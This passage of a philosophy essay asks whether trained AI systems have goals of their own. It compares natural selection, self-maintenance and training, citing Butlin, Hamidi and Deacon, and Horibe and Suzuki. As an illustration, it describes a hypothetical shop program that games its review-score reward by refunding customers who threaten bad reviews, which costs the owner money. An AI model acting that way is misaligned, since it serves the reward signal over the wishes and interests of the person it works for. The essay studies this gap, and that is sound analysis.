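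Butlin extends the idea to machine learning. The table sets out his comparison.

| | Natural selection | Training a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What changes over time | A population | One system |
| What persists or disappears | Inherited traits | Combinations of weights |
| What has effects | The traits of organisms | The system's outputs |
| What the feedback consists of | The number of offspring | An error signal or a reward |
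| What the function is | The effect that made a trait spread | The effect that made the weights persist |

Butlin accepts that the analogy is imperfect. A population contains many individuals that compete, for example, while training usually adjusts a single network. But in both cases a feature exists now because of what earlier versions of it did, and according to the theory, that is why the feature is supposed to do the same.

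Something can have a function without having a goal. The heart has a function but is not an agent, and the same is true of the pattern in the image classifier AlexNet that produces the label "panda". In Butlin's view, a whole system has a goal only if it learned to act for the sake of later rewards, as the shop program did when it learned to charge new customers a low price. The program's goal would be greater reward.

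Corti's objection applies here too. Hearts spread because they pumped, but it does not follow that any heart ought to pump. Butlin avoids the objection by using "norm" to mean any non-arbitrary standard of success. Training can provide norms in this sense, and closure probably can too. If defenders of closure demand more than this from training, they must show that self-maintenance meets the same demand.

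### Whose goals does training produce?

Trainers decide what to reward, but the trained system's goals may still not be theirs, because what they want, what they reward and what the system learns can all differ. Suppose the shop's owner wants loyal customers and trains the program with a reward based on review scores. The program learns that customers who threaten a bad review will back down if it refunds them. The owner never wanted these refunds and loses money on them. They persist because they raised the scores, so the owner's wishes do not explain them.

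A clock that runs fast also departs from its maker's wishes without acquiring a purpose of its own. But the program gives refunds because refunds raised its reward, while good results played no part in making the clock run fast. Still, the owner chose that reward. Butlin notes that learning procedures themselves have functions, which come from natural selection or a designer, and takes this as a reason to be more confident that they create norms. A critic could say that if the procedure serves its designer's purpose, so does whatever it produces.

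Natural selection also gave organisms drives they did not choose. The critic's best answer is that selection has no purposes, so a rabbit's hunger can belong only to the rabbit, while an engineered reward clearly belongs to its designers. This makes genuine agency depend on whether anyone intended the process that produced it. But if breeders deliberately strengthened the appetite of a line of rabbits, the rabbits' hunger would still be their own. So a goal can be a system's own even if someone else intended the system to have it.

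Hamidi and Deacon offer another defense of the critic's position. They say that when an engineer sets a learning system's reward, the system's norms are "borrowed, not generated". Adding a reward for curiosity does not help, because an engineer designs that reward too. Biologists who replace reward with bodily needs, such as keeping the right body temperature, have to explain what set those needs. The usual answer is evolution, but evolution cannot begin without something that already survives and reproduces. Hamidi and Deacon conclude that the explanation ends only with a physical unit that produces and maintains itself, such as an autogen.

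Their argument is more persuasive about the origin of life, since selection does need something to select, than it is about norms. The chain leads to the fact that the autogen persists if its two processes limit each other. Treating this fact as a norm requires the step that Corti rejects. A goal also doesn't have to originate in the system that has it. Children learn most of their languages, manners and ambitions from other people, and these become their own. Defenders can reply that a child already has needs of her own, but they then have to explain how those needs make the learned ambitions hers.

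Living things might instead have goals of a different form from engineered rewards. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, identify the belief that every goal amounts to maximising a reward signal as one of their field's dogmas. Hamidi and Deacon answer that many bodily needs set limits that an animal must stay within, and that no single reward can capture some goals of this kind. In an invented example, an animal can forage, which yields 10 units of food and carries a 4% risk of death, or stay at home, which yields nothing and carries no risk. Its goal is to gather as much food as possible while keeping its average risk at or below 2%. If it forages with probability p, then:

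4p ≤ 2, so p ≤ 0.5

The best policy is to forage half the time, for an average of 5 units. If a single reward instead subtracts a fixed penalty from the food for each percentage point of risk, the animal does best by always foraging when the penalty is below 2.5 and by never foraging when it is above 2.5. At exactly 2.5 every policy scores the same, so no penalty makes foraging half the time the only best policy.

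Limits and rewards differ in form, but that doesn't separate organisms from machines, because an engineer can give a program a limit as easily as a reward. The shop's owner could instruct the program to maximise profit while keeping the chance of a late delivery below 2%, and would have chosen that limit as well.

### Self-generated and specified objectives

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, try to describe what it would mean for a system to generate its own objectives. They look for a loop in which a system compresses its many small-scale states into a few large-scale variables, without an observer's help, and those variables then restrict what the small-scale parts do next. A bacterium, for instance, reduces a great deal of chemistry to a few signals that control its swimming.

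They also describe two gaps. The first is between what the system anticipates and what happens to it, a mismatch the system can use to correct itself. The second is between how the system works and an observer's model of it as pursuing a fixed goal. The table gives their verdicts on several systems. The governor is a device with spinning arms that regulates a steam engine, and the autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress data.

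| System | Forms its own large-scale variables? | Do large-scale variables steer its parts? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | No | No |
| Steam-engine governor | No | Yes | No |
| Autoencoder | Yes | No | No |
| Large language model | Yes | Yes | No, because people specified its objective |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes, minimally |
| Human being | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the fullest degree |

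Language models have both halves of the loop, so the case for excluding them depends entirely on where their objectives came from. Horibe and Suzuki stress that models are often trained further on people's ratings of their answers, which adjusts them to fit an outsider's judgement. The bacterium's organisation, by contrast, serves to maintain its own metabolism.

Some of Horibe and Suzuki's evidence fits this contrast badly. The gut bacterium *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because a rise usually comes shortly before oxygen runs out. When experimenters reversed this relation, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. Horibe and Suzuki take this as evidence that the response belongs to the bacterium's own dynamics. But the change happened in a population over generations, under conditions that the experimenters set. If a bacterium's dynamics remain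 its own after laboratory selection alters them, it is unclear why training would prevent a model's dynamics from being its own.

Horibe and Suzuki could answer that the bacterium also keeps itself alive, whatever shaped its responses. The argument would then rest on self-maintenance again, and the loop would add little to it. Their advice to engineers also relies on self-maintenance. They suggest that to build a genuine artificial agent, engineers should stop minimising errors that outsiders define and create systems that have to maintain their own organisation to persist. An engineer who wrote that requirement into a program would only have specified one more objective, so the requirement would have to come from how the system is built. They leave open how to do this.

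### What each side still has to show

Defenders of closure need to explain why continued existence is good for a bacterium, not just a fact about it. If they make this true by definition, they need to show that their definition explains behaviour better than one based on selection or learning. They also need a reason to treat evolved drives as an organism's own that would not also make trained drives an artificial agent's own. The reason cannot be that these drives keep the organism alive, because a rabbit's urge to mate is as much its own as its hunger and may get it killed.

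Those who think that training can create genuine goals have to show that a program has a goal and not just a habit that someone once rewarded. The owner could test this by blocking refunds and seeing whether the program finds a new way to raise its review scores, such as offering discounts or answering complaints faster. If it does, a fixed habit of giving refunds cannot explain its behaviour. Those who defend this view would still have to explain why higher scores are a success for the program, when it is no better off for having them.
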